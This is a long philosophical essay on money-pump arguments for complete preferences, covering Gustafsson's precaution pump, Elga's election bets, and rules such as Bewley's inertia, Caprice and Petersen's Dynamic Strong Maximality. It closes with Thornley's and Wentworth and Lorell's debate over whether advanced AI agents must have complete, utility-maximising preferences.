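The precautionary principle protects the agent only if it has a safe option, and it has none in a variation that Gustafsson takes from the economist Peter Hammond. The agent first chooses between two menus. One contains A− and B. The other contains A and B−, a souring of B (poetry at slightly lower pay) worth (3, 9). The agent might take A− from the first menu, although the second offered A, or B− from the second, although the first offered B. Both menus carry the same kind of danger, so the principle gives no reason to prefer either.

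If the agent tossed a coin at every stage, it would end up with a dominated outcome half the time. But it could still end up with A or B, so this pump is non-forcing too.

Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump exploits the agent's caution. It has the same structure as the dean's rearranged offers and uses a second pay cut in law (A−−), worth (8, 2). The agent starts with A and knows about all four offers.

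| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− (9, 3) | It receives offer 2 |
| 2 | A−− (8, 2) | It receives offer 3 |
| 3 | B (4, 10) | It receives offer 4 |
| 4 | B− (3, 9) | It keeps A (10, 4) |

The agent would keep A if it declined every offer, but Gustafsson argues that it must accept the first one. He uses precautionary backward induction, a rule that compares what each option might lead to if the agent makes no irrational choices later. Under this rule, choosing X over Y is irrational if X might lead to something the agent likes less than a possible result of Y, while Y could not lead to anything it likes less than a possible result of X.

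At offer 4, the agent has a gap between A and B−, so it might take either. At offer 3, declining might leave it with B−, which is worse than B, and could not leave it with anything it prefers to B, so the rule requires it to accept B. At offer 2, the agent is in effect choosing between A−− now and B later. It has a gap between these too and might take either. At offer 1, declining might leave it with A−−, which is worse than A−, and could not leave it with anything it prefers to A−. The agent must therefore accept A−, although it could have kept A.

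This reasoning seems to assume that the agent would choose rationally at offer 4 even if it could get there only by making an irrational choice. That would be a questionable assumption, because an agent that has just acted irrationally has less reason to trust itself. Gustafsson avoids it with a proof by contradiction in three steps:

- Suppose the agent could reach offer 4 without an irrational choice. The reasoning above would then apply at offer 3 and make it irrational to decline B. But the agent has to decline B to reach offer 4, so the supposition is false.
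- Suppose it could reach offer 3 without an irrational choice. It would have to accept B there, and at offer 2 it might choose either way. Caution would then make it irrational to decline offer 1, which the agent has to do to reach offer 3.
- Suppose it could reach offer 2 without an irrational choice. By the previous step, it would be irrational to go on from there to offer 3, so the agent would accept A−−. At offer 1, it would then be choosing between A− and A−−, and it prefers A−. Declining offer 1 would again be irrational.

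The agent therefore cannot rationally decline the first offer. The pump is forcing because it consists of a single trade that the agent has to make. Gustafsson adds that the loss can be large. If small changes in money don't remove the agent's preference gaps, one can line up many rounds of the pump, with slightly smaller payments in each later round, and first offer to cancel the whole series for a large sum.

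### What the argument assumes

Gustafsson lists ten assumptions. Six are the premises already described: unexploitability, symmetry, separability, the irrationality of ending up with A− when A was available, future-choice independence and rational decomposition. He also relies on his definition of a gap, on backward induction at choices the agent can reach without acting irrationally, and on the possibility that someone could face these four offers. The last assumption, preferential invulnerability, lets him infer from the agent's exposure to the pump that its preferences are irrational. Gustafsson uses future-choice independence, rational decomposition and the irrationality of ending up with A− only to derive the precautionary principle, so anyone who finds that principle obvious can drop those three premises.

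Neither transitivity nor independence is on the list, which matters because the rest of Gustafsson's case for expected utility theory depends on completeness. His money pump for transitivity assumes completeness, his pump for independence assumes both completeness and transitivity, and his argument for continuity assumes all three. In his earlier paper, he argued that the money pump for transitivity fails if rational preferences may be incomplete. If the pump for completeness does not work, the later arguments need new support.

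Gustafsson also answers one of Aumann's original complaints, that completeness requires agents to rank options they will never face. He suggests that preferring one option to another is a disposition to rank it higher if one were to compare the two. A calculator stores a method for adding numbers, not the sum of every pair. On this view, completeness likewise requires only a method for ranking any two options. This answers the worry about limited memory, but not Aumann's worry about comparisons too complex for honest judgement, since an agent torn between law and poetry has already compared them and found that its standards conflict.

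### Why not decline the bad option later?

The obvious objection to the precaution pump is that the agent can refuse every offer and keep A, or refuse the first two and take B. Neither course leads to a dominated outcome or requires the agent to choose against its preferences. The agent accepts a pay cut at offer 1 only to guard against a choice it might make later, and it controls that choice.

Gustafsson replies to a similar objection about cyclic preferences. The candidate at the dean's office cannot be sure of keeping the full professorship by refusing the first offer, because he knows that he would give it up later. Gustafsson agrees that paying at once is therefore sensible, but says that his argument is aimed at the candidate's preferences, which prevent him from securing the post for free, and not at his first choice.

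This reply works less well for an agent with gaps in its preferences. The candidate's preferences would make him trade the full professorship for the assistant one at the last offer, whereas the agent's preferences give it no reason either to accept B− at offer 4 or to keep A. If the agent cannot count on itself to keep A, that is because neither its preferences nor anything else about it settles the choice.

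The agent might instead follow a fixed rule for breaking deadlocks and be certain that at offer 4 it will keep A. Precautions at offer 1 then seem pointless. In the single-souring pump, an agent that is certain it will choose B over A− can treat moving on as a way of getting B, and it does not prefer A to B.

Gustafsson responds that his derivation of the precautionary principle assumes nothing about the agent's beliefs, so it should be no less plausible when the agent is certain. He suspects that the objection seems persuasive because of a different idea, that it would be irrational for the agent to break its own rule when the time comes. That idea would contradict separability, which he defends independently.

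But the agent's certainty makes one of Gustafsson's premises harder to accept. Suppose the agent has always kept to its rule, moves on in the justified belief that it will take B, and then takes A− after all. According to Gustafsson, moving on was irrational, but it is hard to see what was wrong with that choice when the agent made it. He grants that the rationality of a choice may depend on the agent's beliefs about its later choices, and justified certainty that it will take B seems to be a reason to permit moving on.

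Gustafsson also gives a more direct argument for precaution, though he calls it slightly less conclusive. Moving on might lead to A−, which is worse than A, and cannot lead to anything the agent prefers to A.

The comparison changes if the agent can assign a probability to its own later choice. Suppose it expects to take A− with probability q after moving on, and B otherwise. Moving on is then a lottery worth 4 + 5q on u₁ and 10 − 7q on u₂. Keeping A is worth 10 on u₁ and 4 on u₂, so it is always better on u₁ but at least as good on u₂ only if q is at least 6/7. If q is 1/2, moving on is worth (6.5, 6.5), which is worse than keeping A on u₁ and better on u₂, so the agent has a gap between the two options.

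The same calculation undermines the two cautious steps in the precaution pump. At offer 3, the agent prefers to take B at once only if it thinks there is at least a 6/7 chance that it would otherwise end up with B− rather than A. At offer 1, it prefers to take A− only if it thinks there is at least a 7/8 chance that declining would lead to A−− rather than B. An agent with more confidence in itself has a gap at both offers, so it may accept or decline either one.

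The precautionary rule gives a firmer verdict because it treats the possibility of getting B instead of A as no gain, since the agent does not prefer B. But B is better by 6 according to one of the agent's standards. Francis and Gustafsson used much the same point to defend the sweetened gamble, and it is difficult to rely on it there and ignore it here.

A defender of the rule could refuse to let the agent treat its own choices as chance events. The agent decides whether to take A− or B, so it may seem odd for it to bet on what it will do. But if the agent controls its later choice, it can decide now to refuse the worse outcome, and the original objection applies again. The precaution pump therefore works best against an agent that cannot predict or influence its later choice and will not assign it a probability, and incomplete preferences alone do not put an agent in that position.

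Despite these objections, an agent can still end up with A− or B− if it consults only its preferences at each choice and picks arbitrarily when they don't settle the choice. The objections show that its preferences do not force it into a dominated outcome, but it still needs some way to avoid one.

### Two bets on one election

Agents that are unsure of their beliefs face a similar problem. The philosopher Adam Elga, whom Gustafsson cites as a defender of a principle close to rational decomposition, presented it in 2010 with a pair of bets. They can be bets on an election:

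- The first bet loses $10 if the government wins and gains $15 if it does not.
- The second bet gains $15 if the government wins and loses $10 if it does not.

Someone offers the agent the first bet and then immediately offers the second. The agent cares only about money and knows from the start that both offers are coming.

| What the agent accepts | Government wins | Government loses |
|---|---|---|
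| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 |
| Only the first | −$10 | +$15 |
| Only the second | +$15 | −$10 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 |

Suppose the agent's probabilities for a government win range from 0.25 to 0.75. The first bet has an expected gain of $8.75 at 0.25 and an expected loss of $3.75 at 0.75. For the second bet, the figures are reversed. The agent has a preferential gap between accepting and refusing each bet, so its preferences permit it to refuse the first and then the second. It would then get nothing, when accepting both would have earned it $5 whatever happened.

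An agent with a single probability always accepts at least one of the bets. It expects to gain from the first if its probability for a win is below 0.6, and from the second if that probability is above 0.4. Every probability meets at least one of these conditions. Elga concluded that a perfectly rational agent has definite probabilities.

The case is not strictly a money pump, because the agent never pays for anything. A bookmaker who offered both bets would lose $5 to anyone who accepted both, and would gain nothing if the agent refused. The agent therefore ends up with a dominated outcome without being exploited. It has no reason to treat the missed $5 as less serious than a loss, because it cares only about money and prefers $5 to nothing just as firmly as it prefers a law career to the same career at lower pay.

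Defenders of imprecise probabilities can also reply that the agent may accept both bets, so Elga's case is non-forcing, like the single-souring pump. Their opponents will answer that a theory of rationality should forbid the agent to pass up a certain $5, not just permit the agent to take it, and that a theory that judges each bet separately does not forbid this.

A better reply is to have the agent judge the two decisions together. It knows about both bets and prefers accepting both to refusing both, so if it has refused the first, it should accept the second. But it is hard to explain why the earlier refusal should matter. Two people might have the same beliefs and desires and both be offered the second bet, when one has just refused the first bet and the other was never offered it. On this reply, only the person who refused the first bet has to accept the second, although it has the same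 possible results for both people. Anyone who accepts separability will find this hard to believe. Those who reject it can say that the person who refused passed up an opportunity that the other never had.

By contrast, Gustafsson's precautionary rule requires the agent to accept the first bet. If the agent refuses it, it might also refuse the second and end up with nothing, which is worse than the certain $5 it might get by accepting the first. Accepting the first bet cannot lead to anything the agent likes less than a possible result of refusing it, because every other comparison between their possible results is a gap. If the other bet were offered first, the agent would have to accept that one.

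This rules out refusing both bets, but in an odd way. The agent must accept whichever bet comes first, even though it doesn't prefer either bet on its own to refusing. It may then refuse the second bet, because it has a preferential gap between a certain $5 and the single bet. So to avoid the risk of missing a certain $5, the agent must take a bet that could lose it $10.

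## Which rules for sequences of choices prevent dominated outcomes?

In the single-souring pump, the agent can keep law (A) or move on to a choice between law at slightly lower pay (A−) and poetry (B). Several authors have proposed rules that stop the agent from moving on and then taking A−. Ideally, such a rule would still let the agent end up with either A or B, because the agent prefers neither to the other.

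### Bewley's inertia

Bewley assumes that an agent gives up its current plan only for one it prefers. To apply this assumption, we need to know which offers count as new, and he gives three different answers.

In his strictest version, an offer is new if the agent had assigned it zero probability. The agent follows an undominated plan, and when a surprise offer arrives, it switches to a new plan only if it prefers that plan to its current one. With these preferences, a lawyer would turn down a surprise offer of poetry, and a poet would turn down a surprise offer of A−. Since the agent prefers each plan it adopts to the one before, and strict preference is transitive, no series of surprises can leave it with something worse than it had at the start.

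Money-pump arguments, however, are about agents that know every offer in advance. For such agents, Bewley instead assumes that the agent chooses an undominated plan for its whole life at the start and then carries it out. In the career example, the agent prefers keeping A to ending up with A−, so it plans either to keep A or to move on and take B. This prevents the money pump without relying on inertia, but only if the agent sticks to its plan at the second choice, where it has no preference between A− and B.

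Bewley's second version lets the agent foresee an offer and still treat it as new when it arrives. The agent's plan may include accepting the offer only if the agent will then prefer accepting it to declining it. Bewley proves that an undominated plan with this property exists if, roughly, the payoffs from different offers add up and are independent of one another. He remarks that without some assumption like this, such a plan may not exist.

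Inertia can lead to the dominated outcomes it was meant to prevent when an agent foresees offers that depend on the same event, as in Elga's two bets on an election. When the second bet arrives, the agent has a gap between accepting and declining it, whether or not it accepted the first, so inertia requires it to decline. Given that it will decline the second bet, it also has a gap between accepting and declining the first, so it must decline that too. It gets nothing, although it would prefer the certain $5 from accepting both.

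### The insurance example

The third version is for agents that cannot foresee everything. Such an agent accepts an offer it has not planned for only if accepting seems an improvement when it learns of the offer. Bewley tests this version with an example in which the agent ignores an offer it could have foreseen.

The agent spends money in periods 0 and 2, and the utility of spending x in either period is log(1 + x). It receives its income in period 2, which is 3 units in a bad state and 5 in a good one. In period 0 it can borrow against this income without interest. Its probability for the bad state ranges from 1/6 to 1/3. With a small probability α, someone will offer it insurance in period 1 that pays 2 units in the bad state for every unit the agent gives up in the good state.

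Suppose the agent ignores the insurance and borrows 2 units, leaving 1 to spend in the bad state and 3 in the good one. This is the best plan if the probability of the bad state is 1/3, so it is undominated as long as no insurance is possible. If insurance becomes available, the agent could buy a small amount of cover, giving up a/2 units in the good state to receive a units in the bad one. Its expected utility would rise by about a/12 if the probability of the bad state is 1/3 and fall by about a/48 if it is 1/6. The agent therefore has a gap between buying and not buying, so under inertia it does not buy.

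But the agent could have planned to borrow a little more at the start and buy the same amount of cover if it got the chance. The table gives the change in expected utility per extra unit borrowed, for very small increases in borrowing.

| | Bad state has probability 1/6 | Bad state has probability 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone offers insurance | +1/48 | +1/12 |
| Nobody offers insurance | +1/24 | 0 |

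If someone offers insurance, the payout covers the extra debt in the bad state, and the agent pays for both the debt and the insurance in the good state. If nobody offers it, the extra debt reduces the agent's spending in both states. The average change over the two rows is positive at every probability in the agent's range, however small α is. The agent therefore prefers a plan with a small enough increase in borrowing to the original plan.

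Bewley concludes that ignoring the insurance is not rational in this case. If the agent's original plan had been best at some probability below 1/3, ignoring a sufficiently unlikely offer would have done no harm. But he cannot require agents to choose such plans, because sometimes the only undominated plan that improves on an agent's starting point is best at a probability near the edge of its range. He therefore defends the third version on the grounds that people cannot imagine every offer they will get, and that inertia saves them from constantly changing their plans.

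The same problem can arise for an agent with complete preferences. An agent certain that the probability was 1/3 would do better by α/12 for each extra unit it borrowed. Its mistake, like that of Bewley's agent, would be to leave a possible offer out of its plan.

Even where inertia works, Bewley does not think rationality requires it, because choosing a plan that the agent cannot compare with its starting point would be equally rational. Inertia also gives an agent's starting point a lot of influence. If a lawyer and a poet both had the preferences in our example, each would stay in their current career.

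### Never choosing worse than what one turned down

In the 2023 post *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, proposed a policy that allows the agent to change careers. Once the agent has turned down an option, it never chooses anything it likes less than that option. An agent that has turned down A may therefore take B but not A−. Thornley claims that this policy protects agents from every money pump for completeness.

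He also argues that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can use backward induction. Suppose the agent turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The policy rules out Y because the agent prefers X to Y, so the agent has to take Z. This goes against its preferences only if it prefers Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, it also prefers X to Z, so turning down X could only have led to something worse. An agent that foresaw this would have kept X.

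This proof applies to trees in which the agent's own choices determine everything, and the policy needs adjusting when there are chance events. Suppose an agent that cares only about expected winnings turns down $40 for a coin toss that pays $100 on heads and offers a choice of $10 or $5 on tails. The toss is the better option because it is worth $55 on average if the agent takes the $10 on tails. But if the coin lands on tails, both remaining options are worse than the $40 it turned down, and the policy, read literally, forbids both. The agent should instead compare whole plans as they looked before the toss. This reading also gives the right answer for Elga's bets. An agent that has declined the first bet must accept the second, because otherwise it would complete a plan that it likes less than accepting both.

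### Are there any coherence theorems?

Thornley developed the policy in response to AI safety researchers, who often argue from "coherence theorems" that sufficiently advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility. These theorems supposedly state that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. Thornley checked the theorems the researchers cite and found that none of them states this.

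The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, of Savage, and of Bolker and Jeffrey show that one can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if its preferences satisfy certain axioms. Dominated strategies do not appear in these theorems. Cox's theorem and Dutch book arguments are about degrees of belief and do not constrain preferences. Dutch book arguments show that an agent whose beliefs violate the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

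The complete class theorem comes closest. It concerns policies, which specify what an agent will do after each observation it might make. According to the theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible set of circumstances a positive probability. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley traces the mistaken claim to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, which tried to derive expected utility theory from an agent's lack of vulnerabilities. Thornley thinks Omohundro overlooked completeness and therefore confused acyclic preferences with transitive ones.

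Gustafsson's money pumps link completeness to exploitation, but Thornley points out that they are arguments with debatable premises, not theorems. I think he is right, though his conclusion is narrower than his title suggests. The career example proves that an agent with gaps may end up with a dominated outcome if it chooses arbitrarily whenever its preferences permit. The proof depends on that assumption about how the agent chooses, and an agent that follows Thornley's policy does not satisfy it.

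### Caprice

Caprice, a rule from the philosopher Brian Weatherson, requires all of an agent's choices to fit a single utility function in the agent's set. It applies the idea behind E-admissibility to whole plans. The agent may follow a plan only if some function in its set, or some weighted average of these functions, ranks that plan at least as high as every other plan.

In the career example, an agent whose choices fit u₁ keeps A, and one whose choices fit u₂ moves on and takes B. With weight w on u₁ and 1 − w on u₂, moving on fits the weights only if w is at most 1/2, and at all such weights B is better than A−. No weighting therefore fits both moving on and taking A−, so Caprice rules out that sequence. Caprice also prevents the agent from refusing both of Elga's bets, because at every probability at least one has a positive expected gain.

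Whenever the agent prefers one plan to another because every function ranks it higher, the other plan cannot be best on any function. A small exception arises when two plans tie on one function, as law and the law career with more time for writing do, but we can avoid it by using only averages that give every function some weight.

However, Caprice also rules out some outcomes that are not dominated. Suppose the agent can accept or decline a career in law, and if it declines, it can choose between poetry and teaching. Teaching is not the best of the three careers on any weighting, so Caprice forbids declining law and then choosing teaching. Yet the agent does not prefer either of the other careers to teaching, and Thornley's policy would let it become a teacher. Someone who thinks E-admissibility is too strict for a single choice will have the same complaint about Caprice.

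### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Whether an agent avoids dominated outcomes also depends on how it accounts for its own future choices. A myopic agent, like the one in the simplest money pumps, treats each choice as its last. Decision theorists usually distinguish three ways of looking further ahead.

A *naive* agent considers all the plans still available, picks an acceptable one and takes its next step. As Gustafsson explains, the agent does not consider whether it will later depart from the plan. If the agent in the career example uses maximality to evaluate plans, it may move on intending to take B. At the second choice, it evaluates the remaining plans again. A is no longer among them, so A− is now acceptable, and the agent may take it.

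A *sophisticated* agent uses backward induction to predict its later choices, then chooses the best option given those predictions. This works well when its preferences determine its later choices, but an agent with a gap between A− and B has no basis for a prediction. Rabinowicz proposed that the agent should split the problem into parts, each of which assumes a different later choice. The agent should keep A if it would take A− after moving on, but may either keep A or move on if it would take B. It then compares the solutions to these parts and chooses a plan that leads to A or B. To end up with B, it still has to follow that plan at the second choice, and Rabinowicz suggests that it will do so unless it has "a positive reason for deviation".

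At the start, a *resolute* agent chooses the plan it likes best, and it carries that plan out even if it would later prefer to do something else. The philosopher Edward McClennen gave the best-known defence of this approach in 1990. Such an agent never carries out a plan if it originally preferred a different one, so it avoids dominated plans by definition.

It is difficult to explain why the agent would keep to its plan. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) treats an agent at different times as a series of Selves, each with its own criterion of choice. If the Selves do not cooperate, game theory predicts sophisticated choice, which is credible because no Self has to act against its own criterion. Resolute choice requires the Selves to cooperate, and the paper calls its psychological feasibility a fundamental problem.

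This problem is less serious for an agent with preferential gaps than for one with cyclic preferences. The candidate in the dean's office can keep his professorship only by refusing a post he prefers at that moment. When an agent with preferential gaps chooses between A− and B, the Self that makes this second choice can cooperate by taking B without giving up anything it prefers.

### Dynamic Strong Maximality

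Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* develops a rule for all three kinds of agent. It replies to John Wentworth and David Lorell's argument that preferential gaps lead agents to play dominated strategies. Petersen calls an agent *unexploitable* if its preferences can never require it to accept a sure loss, and *opportunistic* if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences permit either. An opportunistic agent is immune to both forcing and non-forcing money pumps.

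Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), builds on Bradley's strong maximality, which permits the same options as maximality when preferences are transitive. Under DSM, the agent may follow any currently acceptable plan that was not previously dominated by another currently acceptable plan.

This description needs careful interpretation. At the second choice in the career example, A− and B are both acceptable, and the agent never preferred B to A−. If we only compare these two plans directly, nothing rules out A−. But Petersen proves that the agent's past self would agree with any plan that DSM later accepts, and its past self would have rejected A− because A was available. The rule must therefore take account of which plans were acceptable at the start. Let S(n) be the set of plans that are strongly maximal among those available at choice n, and let n₀ be the first choice. A version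 of the rule with the required effect is:

the agent may follow plan p at n ⟺ p is in S(n), and either p is in S(n₀) or no plan in S(n) is in S(n₀).

In words, the agent follows a currently acceptable plan that was also acceptable at the start, if there is one. In the career example, two plans are acceptable at the start, either keeping A or moving on and then taking B, so once the agent has moved on, it must take B. If none of the currently acceptable plans was acceptable at the start, the agent may follow any of them, so a past mistake does not leave it without a permissible option.

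DSM also protects the agent from Gustafsson's precaution pump, because the agent does not need to accept a pay cut as a precaution. Only plans that end in A or B are acceptable at the start, so the agent declines the first two offers, both for law at lower pay. When offered B, it may accept or keep A. Although it has a gap between A and poetry at slightly lower pay (B−), it may not accept B− at the last offer, because that plan was not acceptable at the start.

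### What Petersen proves

Petersen's results require only Suzumura consistency, which rules out cycles that contain a strict preference. Every agent with a utility set satisfies it.

Even a myopic agent that uses ordinary strong maximality is unexploitable if it faces no uncertainty. In a pump, the agent is compelled to make each trade only if it prefers the new option to the last. A series of such trades could leave it with something worse than it had at the start only if its preferences formed a cycle. But the agent can still choose A− where its preferences merely permit it, so it is not opportunistic.

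Petersen proves that, without uncertainty, any plan a naive agent using DSM accepts now will remain acceptable as the agent carries it out, and any plan it accepts later was also acceptable earlier. The agent can therefore reach every strongly maximal outcome in the tree and no others. It can also reconsider its plan at each step. In the precaution pump, it could set out to keep A and change its mind when someone offers it B.

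The result for naive agents also holds under uncertainty, as long as the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Bets on an election normally meet this condition, but it fails if someone predicts what the agent will do on seeing money in a transparent box and uses that prediction to decide whether to fill the box. Petersen notes that this restriction applies equally to agents with complete preferences, because it results from how naive agents plan.

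For sophisticated agents, he first proves that strong maximality combined with backward induction and Rabinowicz's splitting procedure does not guarantee that a Suzumura consistent agent is opportunistic. He attributes this to backward induction comparing options locally, while strong maximality violates Set Expansion. This condition requires that if a rule permits two options from a menu and still permits one of them when options are added to the menu, it also still permits the other. The careers example also violates it. The agent may choose either A− or B when these are its only options, but if A is also available, it may still choose B but no longer A−.

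This can lead to a dominated outcome. We can see how by changing only Bob's maths score in Bradley's example of the teacher who knows her students' scores only approximately.

| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 66–76 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher still ranks Ann above Bob and leaves Ann and Carol unranked. But Bob's maths range now overlaps with Carol's, so she ranks him above Carol on English. Suppose she first decides whether to give Carol a prize, and if she does not, she chooses between Ann and Bob. By backward induction, she knows she would choose Ann, so her first decision is between Carol and Ann, and she may choose Carol. But she ranks Bob above Carol and could have given him the prize.

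Bob dropped out of the comparison because the teacher would never choose him over Ann. If the teacher's preferences were transitive, Bob's absence would not matter, because she would also rank Ann above Carol. An agent with a utility set has transitive preferences, so it cannot face this problem.

With DSM, the teacher avoids the problem by considering all three students together. The teacher ranks Bob above Carol, so Carol is not strongly maximal among the three. The teacher therefore passes her over and gives the prize to Ann. Petersen proves that a sophisticated agent using DSM this way always reaches a strongly maximal outcome. The result also holds under uncertainty, even when the probability of an event depends on what the agent plans to do after it. He gives no separate proofs for resolute agents, since they carry out the plan they originally chose.

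All of these results assume precise beliefs. Petersen starts from a theorem of Bradley's that represents an agent by a set of pairs, each with a probability function and a desirability function, but he considers only definite probabilities. This covers the agent torn between law and poetry, but not Bewley's agents or someone with a range of probabilities for an election. DSM does seem to give the right answer for Elga's bets. Refusing both is unacceptable at the start, so an agent that has refused the first must accept the second. But this one example doesn't prove that the results extend to imprecise beliefs.

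To avoid dominated outcomes, the agent also has to know the decision tree. In one of Petersen's examples, an agent chooses A because it thinks the alternative leads only to B, then discovers that the alternative also offered a slightly better version of A. The agent has missed a gain, but an agent indifferent between A and B could make the same mistake.

### Decision-tree separability

When an agent that has passed up A chooses between A− and B, Thornley's policy, Caprice and DSM all require it to take B. If A had never been available, they would let it take either. The agent's preferences and the remaining part of the decision tree are the same in both cases. If these rules are requirements of rationality, they therefore conflict with decision-tree separability. In Gustafsson's formulation, this principle implies that whether an option is rational does not depend on parts of the decision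 tree the agent can no longer reach.

Gustafsson defends the principle by comparing forgone options to sunk costs. When the agent chooses between A− and B, it can no longer get A, so it is hard to see why A should matter. He considers the suggestion that the agent should assume its past choices were rational. On that assumption, the agent would have to take B, because moving on would not have been rational if it led to A−. But he asks why the agent should care whether its earlier choice was rational, since it can no longer change that choice and has no further choices that the assumption could help it predict.

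Gustafsson discusses an apparent counterexample from Mark Machina. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent between giving it to Abigail and giving it to Benjamin, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either without a toss. The coin lands in Abigail's favor, and the mother now prefers to give Abigail the treat. It seems rational for the mother to care about the chance that Benjamin had and lost. Gustafsson replies that she cares about fairness, and that giving Abigail the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from giving it to her without one. The outcomes that are still possible are then enough to explain the mother's preference.

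The agent in the career example could similarly claim that taking A− after passing up A is a different and worse outcome than taking A− when A was never available. Gustafsson thinks this would be irrational, because the only difference is a lost opportunity, and he sees no reason to care about that for its own sake. The mother, by contrast, has a reason to distinguish between her outcomes because she cares about fairness.

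He raises other objections to resolute choice. If an agent must change its preferences to escape a pump, it has conceded that something was wrong with the original ones. If making a plan leaves the agent unable to deviate, making the plan was an extra option missing from the original tree. And it is irrational for the agent to follow a plan when it prefers, all things considered, to depart from it.

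None of these objections applies to what he calls the Conservative Approach, under which an agent follows its plan unless it prefers to do otherwise. This is stricter than DSM, which lets the agent switch between acceptable plans, but neither rule requires the agent to act against its preferences. Gustafsson objects that it is still hard to see why deviating from the plan would be irrational. Suppose that in the precaution pump the agent planned to keep A and has reached the last offer. It never preferred keeping A to taking B−. It rejected the plan of taking B− only because it could have had B instead, and B is no longer available.

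One reply is that separability rules out relying on memory, even though doing so is not a defect. An agent that remembers passing up A knows that taking A− would complete a plan it had good reason to reject, and nothing in its preferences prevents it from using this knowledge. The comparison with sunk costs is also imperfect. Someone who sits through a bad film because the ticket was expensive does something she would rather not do. An agent that takes B because it passed up A does not act against its preferences, since they don't settle the choice between A− and B, and a commitment can settle it without overriding them.

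Looking back has practical drawbacks. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* points out that if an agent's Selves cooperate to any degree, separability fails and dynamic programming is at best an auxiliary tool. Dynamic programming is the standard method of solving a long problem by working backwards and solving each part on its own. An agent that uses DSM also has to remember which plans were acceptable at the start.

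I think this reply defends an agent that follows DSM, but it doesn't show that taking A− is irrational. Gustafsson himself says that the Conservative Approach conflicts with separability only if rationality requires agents to follow it. The same is true of the other rules. Petersen describes the backward-looking part of DSM as a partial tie-breaking rule. If rationality permits both A− and B at the second choice, an agent can make a habit of taking B whenever it has passed up A, and this habit violates nothing. Inertia and Caprice can also be ways of choosing among permitted options.

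A habit is enough for Thornley's purposes, because he wants to know whether advanced AI systems will have complete preferences, not whether rationality requires them. But a habit is not enough to answer Gustafsson, who claims that his case for precaution holds whatever the agent expects itself to do later. Anyone who defends preferential gaps as rational must therefore either make one of these rules a requirement and give up separability, or reject a different premise. The second option seems better to me. An agent that is justifiably certain it will take B has a good reason to move on, and we can accept this without saying that A− would be irrational for this agent but rational for another with the same options and preferences.

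## Does avoiding dominated outcomes make preferences complete in practice?

An agent with preferential gaps can avoid dominated outcomes by habitually following DSM or Caprice. As a side effect, it may come to choose as if it had a single utility function, so that its gaps no longer affect its choices. Petersen calls this "trammelling", and a plainer word for it is completion.

### A committee with vetoes

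John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, once thought that an agent's preferences could stay incomplete. In his post *Why Subagents?*, he modelled an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee. Each member has complete preferences and can veto any trade, so the committee trades what it holds only for something every member prefers. Its preferences follow the unanimity rule, and its vetoes work like Bewley's inertia. No series of trades can return the committee to something it has already traded away, because every trade it accepts raises every member's utility.

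Wentworth was thinking of financial markets, which seemed impossible to exploit even though no utility function described them, because where the traders ended up depended on the path they took. Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, later persuaded him that this model left out contracts. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, explain the role of contracts with an example in which they, as John and David, have to share a pizza.

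| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The committee prefers pepperoni to mushroom because pepperoni gives each member 1 more unit of utility, but it cannot compare anchovy with either. Wentworth and Lorell call preferences *strongly incomplete* when the agent ranks two options but cannot compare some third option with either of them. An agent who prefers law to lower-paid law but cannot compare poetry with either also has strongly incomplete preferences.

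John and David hold one pizza and get three chances to swap its topping for a randomly chosen one. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, which would lower his utility by 1 and raise David's by 2. David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni, which would lower his utility by 1 and raise John's by 2. If both gave up these vetoes, the two swaps would take them from mushroom to pepperoni and leave each better off by 1.

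Such a deal could be bad for David if pepperoni were offered much more often than anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell therefore randomize, at signing, which promises take effect. They set the probabilities so that anchovy is exactly as likely as before. For example, suppose the committee starts with cheese, and each offer is equally likely to be any of the five toppings.

| Final pizza | Both keep their vetoes | Both give way | John gives way; David does with probability 7/9 |
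|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mushroom | 10.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Anchovy | 16.8% | 15.2% | 16.8% |
| Pepperoni | 23.2% | 29.6% | 28.0% |
| Sausage | 48.8% | 48.8% | 48.8% |
| David's expected utility | 3.024 | 3.056 | 3.072 |
| John's expected utility | 3.024 | 3.104 | 3.072 |

The randomised contract only moves 4.8 percentage points of probability from mushroom to pepperoni, so both members gain 0.048 in expected utility. The contract also maximises the expected value of a single utility function, the weighted average that gives David's function 2/3 and John's 1/3. On this average, anchovy and pepperoni tie at 7/3 and mushroom is worth 4/3.

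Wentworth and Lorell argue that a contract of this kind can improve any strongly incomplete preferences. Once no such triple of options remains, the options fall into ranked groups, with no preferences inside a group, and each group can be given a utility. They conclude that only preferences with this structure are stable. A single agent has no members to sign a contract, but it could get the same result by committing in advance or changing its preferences.

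### What the contract needs

Wentworth and Lorell present this argument as intuitive rather than rigorous, and list several weak points. One is that the members are oddly short-sighted when they trade, ignoring future offers that they take into account when they sign the contract. This would make sense if someone else, such as a designer, did the planning, or if evolution or a training process had shaped the preferences beforehand.

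The example also assumes that every offer replaces whatever pizza the members hold. If people offered particular swaps instead, a topping could be valuable for what it can be traded for. For example, if many vegetarians would trade a sausage pizza for a mushroom one, John and David should want mushroom even though neither likes it much. The members would then have to compare what each pizza might lead to, and these values change as time runs out or as the members learn more. Their contract would have to be a policy for responding to such changes, not a fixed ranking.

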